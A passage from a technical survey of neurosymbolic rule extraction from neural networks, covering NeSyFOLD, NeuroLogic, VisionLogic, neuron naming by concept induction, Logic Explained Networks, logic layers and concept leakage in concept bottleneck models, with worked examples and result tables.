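NeSyFOLD works on convolutional networks and treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one symbol. A filter outputs a grid of activations, its feature map, with high values where the picture contains the pattern that the filter detects. Padalkar and colleagues first condense this grid to a single number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. They then compare the norm with a threshold that depends on the filter's norms over the whole training set:

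θ = 0.6 × (mean of the filter's norms) + 0.7 × (their standard deviation)

The weights 0.6 and 0.7 are settings. If a filter's norms have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, its threshold is 0.6 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. A feature map whose only nonzero entries are 3 and 4 has a norm of 5, so the filter counts as on for that picture.

The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column for each filter. It goes to FOLD-SE-M, one of the FOLD family of learners that produce default rules with exceptions. One setting limits how many examples the main part of a rule may cover wrongly, relative to those it covers correctly. Another sets the smallest number of training pictures that a rule must cover. A typical rule looks like this:

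class 2 if filter 54 is on, filter 3 is off and exception 1 does not apply

A separate rule defines exception 1. The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the class. They can already classify pictures. The convolutional layers supply the filter values, and the rules replace all the later layers.

To name the filters, Padalkar and colleagues use ADE20K, a collection of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled the objects:

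1. For each filter in the rules, find the ten pictures that give it the highest norm.
2. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the picture and use it as a mask, so that only the region where the filter responded stays visible.
3. For each kind of object, calculate its share of the visible pixels, and add up these shares over the ten pictures.
4. Rescale the totals and name the filter after the object with the highest score, together with any other object whose score is within a chosen margin of it.

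If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the filter the name "cabinets, door". With filter 54 named "bathtub" and filter 3 named "bed", the rule above defines a bathroom as a room with a bathtub and no bed, unless the exception applies.

This approach still needs labelled pictures, and outlining every object in a picture takes far longer than answering one yes-or-no question about it. But the outlines already existed for these scenes, and the same pictures can be used to name every filter. Where no outlines exist, Padalkar and colleagues suggest outlining only the top pictures for each filter, or having a segmentation model draw the outlines.

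They tested the system on photographs of scenes and on the German traffic signs. For each task, they further trained VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Distinct symbols in the rules | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes (bathroom, bedroom) | 97% | 92% | 93% | 16 | 28 |
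| 3 scenes (the same and kitchen) | 94% | 84% | 85% | 28 | 49 |
| 5 scenes | 85% | 64% | 67% | 56 | 131 |
| 10 scenes | 70% | 42% | 46% | 84 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 206 | 418 |

With two scenes, the rules describe the network reasonably well and are short enough to read, but with ten they disagree with it on more than half of the pictures. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds. A norm of 3.9 and a norm of 12 both become "on", and the more classes there are, the more filters matter and the more information the thresholds discard. The ten-scene network was also weak to begin with, and its rules came only from the tenth of each class's pictures that it classified most confidently.

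One remedy is to retrain the network with Elite BackProp, which trains the network to rely on a few strongly responding filters for each class. Averaged over seven tasks, this cut the number of conditions from 120 to 36 and raised fidelity slightly, from 78% to 80%. ERIC, an earlier system that also extracts rules from filters, produced rules with 211 conditions and 70% fidelity. But the shorter rules from Elite BackProp describe the retrained network, so the method suits a developer who can still choose which network to use but doesn't help someone who has to examine a network already in service.

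Later versions of the system also try to lose less information when they threshold the filters' outputs. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) first merges filters with similar feature maps into groups, which should help where several filters detect the same thing. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, trained the filters so that their outputs were already close to "on" or "off", which again means changing the main network. Rule sets shrank by 53% on average, and the rules' accuracy came within about 3% of the network's.

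### Choosing neurons by their contribution

NeSyFOLD thresholds every filter and leaves the selection to the rule learner, which becomes difficult with a thousand classes. Two systems from 2025, NeuroLogic and VisionLogic, narrow the choice beforehand. In most image classifiers, the last layer calculates a score for each class *c* from the activations z of the layer before it, and the highest score wins:

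score of c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Each product wⱼzⱼ is the contribution of neuron *j* to class *c*, so it is easy to see which neurons matter most for each class.

NeuroLogic is the work of Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they took the 15 neurons with the highest average contribution to each class. They set each neuron's threshold t by searching for the value with the highest "purity":

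purity(t) = (share of class c's pictures at or above t) + (share of all other pictures below t)

A threshold that includes 90% of the garbage truck pictures and excludes 80% of all other pictures has a purity of 1.7, out of a maximum of 2. NeuroLogic then records which combinations of "on" and "off" occur among the training pictures of a class and joins them with "or". The resulting rules classified 71.27% of pictures correctly, compared with 76.13% for the network.

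This is impressive for a thousand classes, compared with NeSyFOLD's 42% for ten scenes. But NeuroLogic does not search for a short formula. A class has on average 236 combinations of 15 values each, or about 3,500 conditions, which is too many for a person to read.

VisionLogic, from *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), sets its thresholds differently. For each class, it finds the neuron whose contribution ranks highest on average. The threshold is that neuron's lowest activation among the correctly classified pictures of the class in which it contributed more than any other neuron. In networks with negative activations, a neuron can also have a second symbol, for "strongly negative", because a negative activation multiplied by a negative weight raises the score.

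VisionLogic also gives up exact matching. For each class, it ranks the symbols by how often they are active in the training pictures. It then assigns a new picture to the class in which the picture's active symbols have the best average rank. If a picture has two active symbols, ranked 1st and 3rd for "jay" but 10th and 2nd for "vulture", the averages are 2 and 6, and the picture is classified as a jay.

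Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic on two convolutional networks and two transformers, using the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet.

| Network | Design | Network's accuracy | VisionLogic's accuracy | Fidelity | Symbols on in a picture | Symbols in a class's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 80.9% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 9 | 567 |
| ConvNet-Base | convolutional | 83.8% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 34 | 825 |
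| ViT-B | transformer | 81.1% | 65.0% | 70.5% | 43 | 1,077 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 81.5% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 54 | 1,227 |

Fidelity is higher than accuracy in every row, which can only happen if VisionLogic reproduces some of the network's mistakes. For ResNet-50 the gap is 4.4 points, so the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 4.4% of the pictures, which is more than a fifth of the network's errors. This is good evidence that the symbols capture something about the network and not only about the pictures. Calling the result "logic rules" is generous, though, because a ranking of 567 symbols doesn't define a class the way "war trains and empty trains" does. The explanation of how ResNet-50 classifies a single picture has nine or ten symbols, which is much closer to something a person could use.

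Both systems find names by covering parts of pictures. VisionLogic fills a box in the picture with random noise and checks whether the symbol switches from on to off. It adjusts the box to find the smallest region with this effect, then keeps only that region and fills the rest of the picture with noise. If the symbol is still on, the region is enough by itself to activate it. People then compare the regions from many pictures and judge what they have in common. Although this last step relies on human judgement, the evidence is stronger than NeSyFOLD's, which is only which objects appear where a filter responds.

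The names can be accurate and still too coarse. Geng and colleagues give two named rules from NeuroLogic:

- nose, ears and legs → English springer (a breed of dog)
- tyres, truck body and truck head → garbage truck

The first rule fits all 892 of the springer pictures counted, and the second fits 779 of 904 garbage truck pictures. These figures don't measure how many pictures from other classes also satisfy the rules. Taken literally, the first rule would classify every dog as an English springer. The neurons presumably respond to noses and ears of a particular look, but a human-assigned label such as "nose" leaves out that detail.

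### Rules that end in the inputs

If the inputs already mean something to a reader, the hidden neurons don't need names. Geng and colleagues show this with NeuroLogic on a classic dataset of 150 irises, each with four measurements. Their network has two hidden layers of 12 neurons. NeuroLogic's rules over the first layer were:

- Setosa if neurons 3, 10 and 11 are on
- Virginica if neurons 5, 6 and 9 are on
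- Versicolor if neurons 3, 4, 8, 10 and 11 are all off

The network had no neurons specific to Versicolor and recognised it by the absence of the other two species. A person who began with a list of Versicolor's features would probably have missed this.

Each neuron in the first layer compares a weighted sum of the four measurements with a threshold. Geng and colleagues replaced these sums with simple limits on single measurements, which left a short petal as the only condition for Setosa. The simplified rules were right 95.83% of the time. A decision tree trained directly on the flowers was right 96.67% of the time, so the network was unnecessary for classification alone.

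NeuroLogic became unwieldy on a larger network, with four layers of 256 neurons, that recognises handwritten digits. Its rules classified 89.38% of test pictures correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network, and averaged more than 1,600 combinations per digit.

xDNN(ASP), the system by Trieu and Son, follows the network through all its layers. Their "exactly one of two inputs" network, mentioned earlier, has four neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second, but the rules turn out to need only one from each. In the table, B is the neuron from the first hidden layer and A is the one from the second.

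| Inputs | Activation of B | Activation of A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The system works backwards from the output, using a standard decision-tree learner called C5.0 at each step:

1. It learns the output from the second hidden layer. The output is 0 if A ≤ −0.372, and it is 1 if that condition cannot be derived.
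2. "A ≤ −0.372" now becomes the thing to predict, from the first hidden layer. It holds if B ≤ 0.223, and also if B > 0.746.
3. Finally, it learns the two conditions on B from the inputs. B ≤ 0.223 holds when both inputs are off, and B > 0.746 holds when both are on.

Putting the steps together, the output is 0 when both inputs are off or both are on, and 1 otherwise. The rules are correct, and they also show how the network gets there. B has its lowest value when both inputs are off and its highest when both are on, and A is low in exactly these two cases. (C5.0 placed every threshold exactly on one of the observed activations. This is harmless with four possible inputs, but with continuous ones a slightly different input could land on the wrong side.)

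Trieu and Son then used 1,000 examples with ten numerical features, of which only two affected the class. Here, unlike with the irises, extracting rules through the hidden layers was worthwhile. The best network was 96.3% accurate and its rules 94%, while a decision tree trained directly on the data reached only 84.4%. When three features affected the class, the network was 91.9% accurate, the rules 83.4% and the tree 52.3%, little better than guessing.

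The rules also showed that only a few hidden neurons had much influence on the output. Trieu and Son trained a new network with 10 hidden neurons instead of 128, and it did about as well (92.1%). Naming the neurons would have added nothing to that result. However, the rule set grows in proportion to the network, and they concede that a person may find it hard to inspect. For a network that classifies photographs, the last step would also give rules in terms of pixel brightness, the problem that prompted the search for names.

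### One neuron, several concepts

VisionLogic's noise tests clearly showed that some neurons have more than one meaning. In ResNet-50, symbol 1878 responds both to the ears of foxes and to the tops of churches, possibly because both are triangular. Symbol 1916 switches off when noise covers either a squirrel's tail or its paws. NeuroLogic has similar cases, such as a neuron that responds to the doors and windows of churches and to the windscreens of garbage trucks.

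An honest name for such a neuron is a disjunction:

Symbol1878 ≡ FoxEars ⊔ ChurchTop

NeSyFOLD's margin produces names of this kind automatically. If a rule has three such names and each has two possible meanings, a picture can satisfy the rule in eight ways. A reader will usually guess the right one from the class, for example by ruling out fox's ears in a rule for churches. But the guess fails on unusual pictures, where an explanation would be most useful.

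Padalkar and colleagues checked the names NeSyFOLD gave to filters by looking for the named object in the region where each filter responded. If a name listed several objects, only one had to be visible. Filters passed more often with a wider margin, which is unsurprising, since a wider margin gives longer names and a longer name is more likely to include a visible object.

Several neurons can also share one concept. ResNet-50 has a second symbol for fox's ears, number 170, which stays on when the ears move to another part of the picture. But the squirrel's-tail symbol switches off when the tail moves, so "has a squirrel's tail" is not quite the right name either.

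Another problem is that the highest-ranked symbol of a class can represent the whole object. Geng and colleagues found that in the classes "church" and "squirrel", covering any one part of the object left this symbol on, and only covering the whole object switched it off. Its natural name is therefore the name of the class. A rule that classifies a picture as a church because the church symbol is on may be faithful to the network, but it doesn't explain how the network recognizes a church.

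Researchers can describe the same neuron inconsistently. The NeuroLogic paper describes neuron 1196 first as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and roadside buildings, and later as responding to the body of the truck. One of these descriptions may be a misprint, but a rule containing either name would look equally plausible.

### Testing a name on new pictures

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, treat every name as a hypothesis and test it on pictures that played no part in choosing it. Their main network is a ResNet that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene with about 86% accuracy. They tried to name the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer, using *concept induction*, the kind of search that DL-Learner performs:

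1. Run 1,370 pictures through the network. For each neuron, the positive examples are the pictures that produce at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples are those that produce at most 20%.
2. Link the labelled objects in the pictures to a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia.
3. Use ECII, the faster alternative to DL-Learner, to find a class or combination of classes that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones. The best result is the candidate name.
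4. Search Google Images for the name and run 80% of the pictures found through the network. The name counts as confirmed if at least 80% of these activate the neuron.
5. Use the remaining 20% for a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by rank. It checks whether the neuron's activations are higher for pictures of the named thing than for pictures found under other names.

For neuron 1, the search returned "crosswalk". Of 186 new pictures of crosswalks, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the pictures found under other names. In the final test, 43 of the 47 remaining crosswalk pictures activated it.

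Fourteen of the 64 neurons responded to no pictures. Of the other 50, 20 (40%) had names that were confirmed, and 19 of these names also passed the Mann–Whitney test. The exception was "building", the name of a neuron activated by 81% of building pictures but also by 73% of other pictures.

Before the test, the 30 rejected names had looked as good as the rest. ECII scores a name by its *coverage*, the share of the original examples it sorts correctly, and all 50 names scored at least 96%. "Paper towels and jar" scored 99.9%, but none of the 87 new pictures activated the neuron. With two million classes to choose from, chance fits are common, and coverage is easy to inflate when most of the examples are negative.

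The 40% figure is worrying for anyone who wants to use the names in rules. If each unchecked name had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three names in a three-neuron rule would be right only 6.4% of the time.

Even a confirmed name can be unreliable, because the 80% criterion ignores false alarms. The name "central reservation" passed because 95.5% of pictures with a central reservation activated its neuron, but so did 85.0% of pictures without one. A rule that took any activation of this neuron to mean that a picture has a central reservation would be wrong about most pictures.

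Dalal and colleagues examine two ways to reduce such errors. A stricter threshold helps a good deal. Only 19.7% of the pictures without a central reservation activated the neuron above 40% of its maximum, though this threshold must also miss some pictures that have one. The other way is to combine neurons. Two neurons were linked to pillows, but pictures without pillows activated them 61% and 67% of the time. Both neurons activated for only 46% of the pictures without pillows, and still for 97.6% of those with pillows. With the threshold at 20% of the maximum, the share of pictures without pillows that activated both fell to 9.6%. Combining neurons is a step back towards mapping networks, which combine many neurons using learned weights instead of a plain "and".

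The same tests confirmed eight names from CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to common English words using a model trained on pictures and text. GPT-4, given lists of the objects in the positive and negative pictures, had 27 names confirmed, more than concept induction. But many of GPT-4's names were "kitchen", "bathroom", "bedroom" or "living room", which are also the main network's output classes. Broad names like these are easier to confirm, but they are less useful in a theory because a rule like "a kitchen is a picture that activates the kitchen neuron" is circular. "Shower stall and cistern" is more useful because it names objects that might make the picture a bathroom.

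### Transformers and language models

Transformers, which underlie language models and many recent image classifiers, split an input into pieces, such as image patches or word fragments, and their attention layers repeatedly mix information between the pieces. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that convolutional networks suit rule extraction better than transformers because a single filter naturally detects a local visual concept.

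VisionLogic's results partly support this. The two transformers averaged 43 and 54 active symbols per picture, compared with nine for ResNet-50, and Geng and colleagues saw that a single concept tended to affect more symbols in transformers. But the convolutional ConvNet-Base averaged 34, so attention can't fully explain the difference. Geng and colleagues suggest that the activation function also matters, since ResNet-50's turns negative values into zero and leaves fewer neurons active. The survey also describes NeSyViT, a version of the NeSyFOLD approach for vision transformers. It adds a layer in which few neurons are active at a time, and learns rules over those neurons with FOLD-SE-M.

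In language models, researchers often study *sparse features* instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, and features are usually easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers mostly name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead looked for explicit rules to describe features in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

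Their rules describe attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Two numbers, both calculated from the model's weights, determine what a pair of features does. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current word draws information from a feature of an earlier word. The value score measures whether that information raises or lowers the output feature. Three kinds of rule follow:

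- If both scores are high, the pair switches the output feature on. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" after an earlier "If".
- If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the earlier word suppresses the output feature. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but a "twitter" in the text suppresses it.
- If several words compete, the result can depend on how often each occurs. One feature responds more strongly when "games" appears repeatedly.

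Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each head, predicting that a feature would be on if any of its rules of the first kind applied. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and the rules fit them less well. The test was fairly easy because it left out texts with weak activations, where a rule is most likely to fail. The positive examples were the 100 texts with the highest activations, and the negative examples had an activation of zero.

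Any method that names neurons from their strongest examples can miss suppressing rules. Someone who read only the texts that activate the "com" feature would call it "web address" and not learn that "twitter" suppresses it, because texts containing "twitter" would not be among them. More than a quarter of the first-layer features had a suppressing rule. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding the suppressing word to the start of texts that normally activated the feature. Each additional copy lowered the activation further.

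These rules are still far from a theory of a language model's answers. They describe single features in a small model, one attention head at a time, and 100 rules for one feature are already more than most people would want to read. In the first layer the rules refer directly to words, but in later layers they refer to other features, which need their own descriptions. Friedman and colleagues leave connecting the rules across heads and layers to future work.

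## Training a concept-based model whose formulas can be read off

Another approach starts from named concepts, as Ferreira and colleagues did, so there are no unnamed neurons to name after the rules are extracted. It replaces their search through formulas with ordinary neural network training. Researchers train a second network to predict the classes from concept values, and they keep its design simple enough that a program can then translate it into logic. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) named this family of models.

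### Replacing a classifier or imitating one

A Logic Explained Network can replace the original classifier, learning from the correct labels and making the predictions itself. If the inputs are pictures, another network first predicts the concepts, so the combined system might identify a bird from its predicted bill shape and wing colour. This is called a *concept bottleneck model* because all information about the class is supposed to pass through the concepts. Its formulas describe the new system, not any classifier it replaced.

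The second network has to imitate an existing network to describe it. Ciravegna and colleagues train it with the same cross-entropy loss used for mapping networks, but with the existing network's output in place of the correct label.

Training a concept-based model to imitate the main network adds a source of error, because the formula may misdescribe the concept-based model and that model may differ from the main network. A user should therefore compare the formula directly with the main network.

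Nearly all the published evidence comes from networks that replace a classifier rather than imitate one. Only one of Ciravegna and colleagues' six experiments imitates another network, which predicts whether intensive-care patients will survive. Their preferred design, the µ network, matched that network's predictions for 79.44% of patients, and they report a fidelity of 88.37% for its formulas. These figures are hard to trust because the formulas' fidelity, accuracy, length and consistency all match, to two decimals, those from a separate experiment in which the µ network replaced the classifier. Yet the sample formulas from the two experiments differ. One predicts death for elderly stroke patients without atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and the other requires atrial fibrillation.

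### The entropy layer

A formula over 90 concepts would usually be far too long to read, so training has to push the network towards using only a few. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, designed a first layer that does this separately for each output class:

1. **Weigh each concept.** Concept *j* feeds several neurons. Its weight γⱼ is the sum of the absolute values of all its connections to them.
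2. **Make the concepts compete.** A softmax turns the weights into shares that add up to 1: αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(γ/τ) over all concepts). A low temperature τ gives nearly everything to the leading concept, while a high one evens out the shares.
3. **Rescale.** Dividing every share by the largest one gives the leading concept a relevance of exactly 1.
4. **Dim the inputs.** The layer multiplies each concept's value by its relevance before passing it on, so the rest of the network hardly receives the irrelevant concepts.

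Steps 2 and 3 together give concept *j* a relevance of e^((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), where γₘₐₓ is the largest weight, so for a fixed τ the relevance depends only on how far γⱼ is below γₘₐₓ.

The training loss also includes a penalty, λ times the entropy of the shares:

H = −(α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + … + αₖ ln αₖ)

Entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all concepts have equal shares. In a small test, Barbiero and colleagues compared this penalty with the more common penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The class depended on only two features, but under the common penalty an unrelated third feature kept a relevance of about 0.99. The entropy penalty reduced the relevance of unrelated features to almost zero.

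After training, the program keeps only the concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5. It runs the examples through the network, converts each concept value and output to "yes" or "no" at a threshold of 0.5, and records the results as rows of a truth table. Each row with the output "yes" becomes a conjunction of concepts and negated concepts. The program ranks these conjunctions by how many examples they cover and joins them with "or", one at a time, as long as each addition makes the formula more accurate on validation data. Standard algorithms can then shorten the formula, for example from "(person and nose) or (nose and not person)" to "nose".

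### A case with three concepts

Take an invented network that recognises Type A trains from the concepts "war train" (W), "empty train" (E) and "long train" (L). Each concept feeds two neurons, and training has produced these weights:

| Concept | Connections | γ | Share at τ = 0.7 | Relevance at τ = 0.7 | Relevance at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.5, −1.5 | 4.0 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2.0, 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
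| L | 0.6, −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

At τ = 0.7 the entropy is 0.72, compared with 1.10 for three equal shares, and "long train" drops out of the formula. At τ = 5, the same connections would keep it in. (Barbiero and colleagues used both of these temperatures, depending on the dataset.)

With τ = 0.7, six pictures give the following values:

| Picture | W | E | L | Output | Row of the truth table |
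|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.97 | W yes, E no → yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.93 | W yes, E no → yes |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.95 | W no, E yes → yes |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.06 | W no, E no → no |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | W no, E no → no |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.61 | W no, E no → yes |

Pictures 1 and 2 contribute W ⊓ ¬E, and picture 3 contributes ¬W ⊓ E. Picture 6 would contribute ¬W ⊓ ¬E, but that would also admit pictures 4 and 5. If the validation pictures are similar, adding it lowers the accuracy, so the program leaves it out. The result is

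TypeA ≡ (WarTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain) ⊔ (¬WarTrain ⊓ EmptyTrain)

The ontology's definition is WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain. The formula differs from it only for a train that is both, which cannot exist. The table has no row for that combination, so a program allowed to fill in missing rows with any value could shorten the formula to the ontology's version.

The formula agrees with the network on five of the six pictures. In picture 6, the network accepted the train because two intermediate concept values were together enough, and the formula cannot express that kind of combination.

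### Results in 2021

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy layer on four tasks. The layer replaced the classifier in all four, so fidelity here means agreement between the formulas and the new network. Length is the number of terms in a formula.

| Task | Concepts | Accuracy | Ordinary network's accuracy | Decision tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Formula length | Tree's rule length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
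| Survival in intensive care | 90 | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Is a country an electoral democracy? | 82 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.6% | 90.9% | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| Is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 10 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| 200 bird species | 108 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 81.6% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 45.9 |

The networks lost almost no accuracy by classifying from concepts, and on three of the four tasks their formulas were short enough to read at a glance. The comparison is a little unfair to the decision trees, because Barbiero and colleagues limited the trees' depth to keep the rules short.

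The intensive-care formulas misdescribe the network for about one patient in five. They must be leaving out concepts or rows that the network uses, because the clinical features were already yes-or-no values and thresholding them can't have caused the errors. A formula of 3.5 terms is easy to read, but probably too short for this network.

The digit formulas have the opposite problem. The formula for odd digits joins five rows of ten terms, and each row affirms one odd digit and rules out the other nine, as in "one, and not zero, and not two" and so on. One of Ciravegna and colleagues' µ networks gave a much shorter formula for even digits, "not one, three, five, seven or nine". Both styles are correct because every picture shows exactly one digit.

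The bird results depend on how the researchers prepared the labels. They kept an attribute for a species only if at least half of that species' pictures showed it, which removes most of the variation within a species. A few attributes are then enough to tell species apart, but a formula may describe a typical bird of the species better than the bird in the picture.

The formulas also varied between training runs. Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the same concepts recurred when they trained on different parts of the data. Consistency was 100% for digits, but only 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care. When many concepts carry overlapping information, several short formulas can fit about equally well, so a reader who sees only one may read too much into which concepts it uses.

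### Newer logic layers

Several later models build "and" and "or" into the neurons themselves, so that the formula is part of the network. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, give each input of an "and" neuron a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight is the probability that the rule requires the concept, and a negative one the probability that it requires the concept's absence. For concept values c₁ to cₙ, the neuron outputs

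a × (factor for c₁) × … × (factor for cₙ)

where the factor is 1 − w(1 − c) for a positive weight and 1 − |w|c for a negative one. The number *a* is the probability that the class applies when all the visible conditions hold, which allows for relevant facts missing from the data.

Training might leave weights of 0.80 for "ball", −0.65 for "green" and 0.15 for "heavy". These are hard to interpret, so the program rounds them one at a time, choosing whichever value gives the lower loss. The result might be 1, −1 and 0, which means "a ball that is not green". A layer of "or" neurons then combines the rules.

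Perreault and colleagues compared their model with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a similar network that adds up its rules with learned weights at the end. They tested both models on tables of data and measured their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Dataset | Neural Logic Network: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe: has × won? | 100% | 8 | 100% | 314 |
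| Chess endgames | 99.3% | 9 | 99.5% | 462 |
| Monk's second problem (an artificial logic puzzle) | 79.2% | 19 | 95.3% | 101 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 98.1% | 7 | 98.9% | 35 |
| Adult (a large standard dataset) | 65.4% | 69 | 80.3% | 2,855 |

The tic-tac-toe result best demonstrates this approach. The network found exactly the eight winning lines (three rows, three columns and two diagonals) from finished boards alone. In another run, it replaced the two diagonals with "if a diagonal has no ○ on it, × wins", which is equally accurate on finished boards but a different theory. The network did much worse than the RRL where no short set of rules exists, and rounding the weights was slow.

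Other recent models use weighted sums of rules. In *LogicCBMs*, Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025) pair up concepts and train the model to choose among 16 logical operations for each pair. "Exactly one of a and b", for example, becomes a + b − 2ab, which is correct when a and b are 0 or 1 and varies smoothly in between. The model reached 81.1% on the bird dataset, against 75.2% for a standard concept bottleneck model. One rule it learned was that a grasshopper sparrow has either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both.

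Such a rule is readable, but the model chooses a species by adding up many rules with different weights, so a reader can't conclude from one satisfied rule that the bird is a grasshopper sparrow. The weighted sum is part of the theory, and it is about as hard to follow as any other linear model with many inputs.

### Information hidden between 0 and 1

Picture 6 in the worked case illustrates the main objection to this approach, which is that the network uses concept values between 0 and 1 while the formula distinguishes only yes from no. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) fall in the same row of the truth table. If the network classifies them differently, no formula over these two concepts can express the difference. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones when this happens.

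Some of the lost information is only uncertainty about whether the concept is present. *Concept leakage* is more troubling, because the value then carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", on pictures that contain neither. The correct concept values are always "no", so they can't help, but values between 0 and 1 still help to predict the class, presumably because some digits look a little more like a 5 than others.

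*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by the condition

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is its predicted value, Y is the class, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Information can also leak between concepts. For example, if the predicted value for "passenger train" is slightly higher for long trains, a model can use train length even if "long train" doesn't appear in its formula.

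A model can predict concepts accurately and still encode other information in their values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the value for "young", because the team name helped it to recognise pictures of men.

Vemuri and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be large, although they didn't set out to measure it. Standard concept bottleneck models lost accuracy on all three main datasets when they had to use yes-or-no values:

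| Dataset | Values between 0 and 1 | Yes-or-no values |
|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 75.2% | 63.6% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 55.4% | 47.4% |

Part of this loss is surely legitimate doubt, but a second comparison is harder to explain that way. When Vemuri and colleagues trained their model on the true bird concepts, it reached 64%, but with concept values predicted from the pictures it reached 81.1%. Predicted concepts should not be more useful than true ones. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the surplus over the best accuracy that any model could reach with the true concepts. The 17-point gap is a strong warning sign of leakage, but not an exact measurement, because the 64% is only what one model achieved.

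*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies two more direct tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the pictures, so that they contain no information about the classes, and then retrains the model. A model that still classifies well must be leaking class information that the labels don't contain. The second replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones and checks whether accuracy drops. A "label-free" model, which obtains its concepts without human labels, leaked strongly because its final layer used class information in the continuous concept values. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

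The simplest remedy is to apply the threshold before the second network receives the concepts. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) does this at 0.5 and adds the negation of every concept as an extra input. Thresholding reduces accuracy, though logic layers can recover some of it. In *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell benign from malignant skin conditions, then tested them on images from a different source.

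| Model | Concept values | Accuracy, original collection | Accuracy, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | between 0 and 1 | 76.4% | 62.4% |
| The same with a threshold | yes or no | 73.5% | 63.8% |
| Gao and colleagues' logic layers | yes or no | 76.0% | 73.5% |

Gao and colleagues argue that leaked information is specific to the training pictures, so models that rely on it fail on new ones. The results fit this explanation, but the advantage over the standard model on the new collection is smaller by F1 score (63.4% against 57.5%) than by accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from how the models handle unequal numbers of benign and malignant cases.

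Thresholds don't stop leakage completely, as another of their results shows. On white blood cells, the plain model with a threshold got only 64.5% of the concept values right but 98.2% of the cell types. It was evidently using the concept values to encode the cell type. Three yes-or-no values are enough to distinguish five cell types, and the model had many more available. Any formula over those concepts would be short and accurate but badly misleading.

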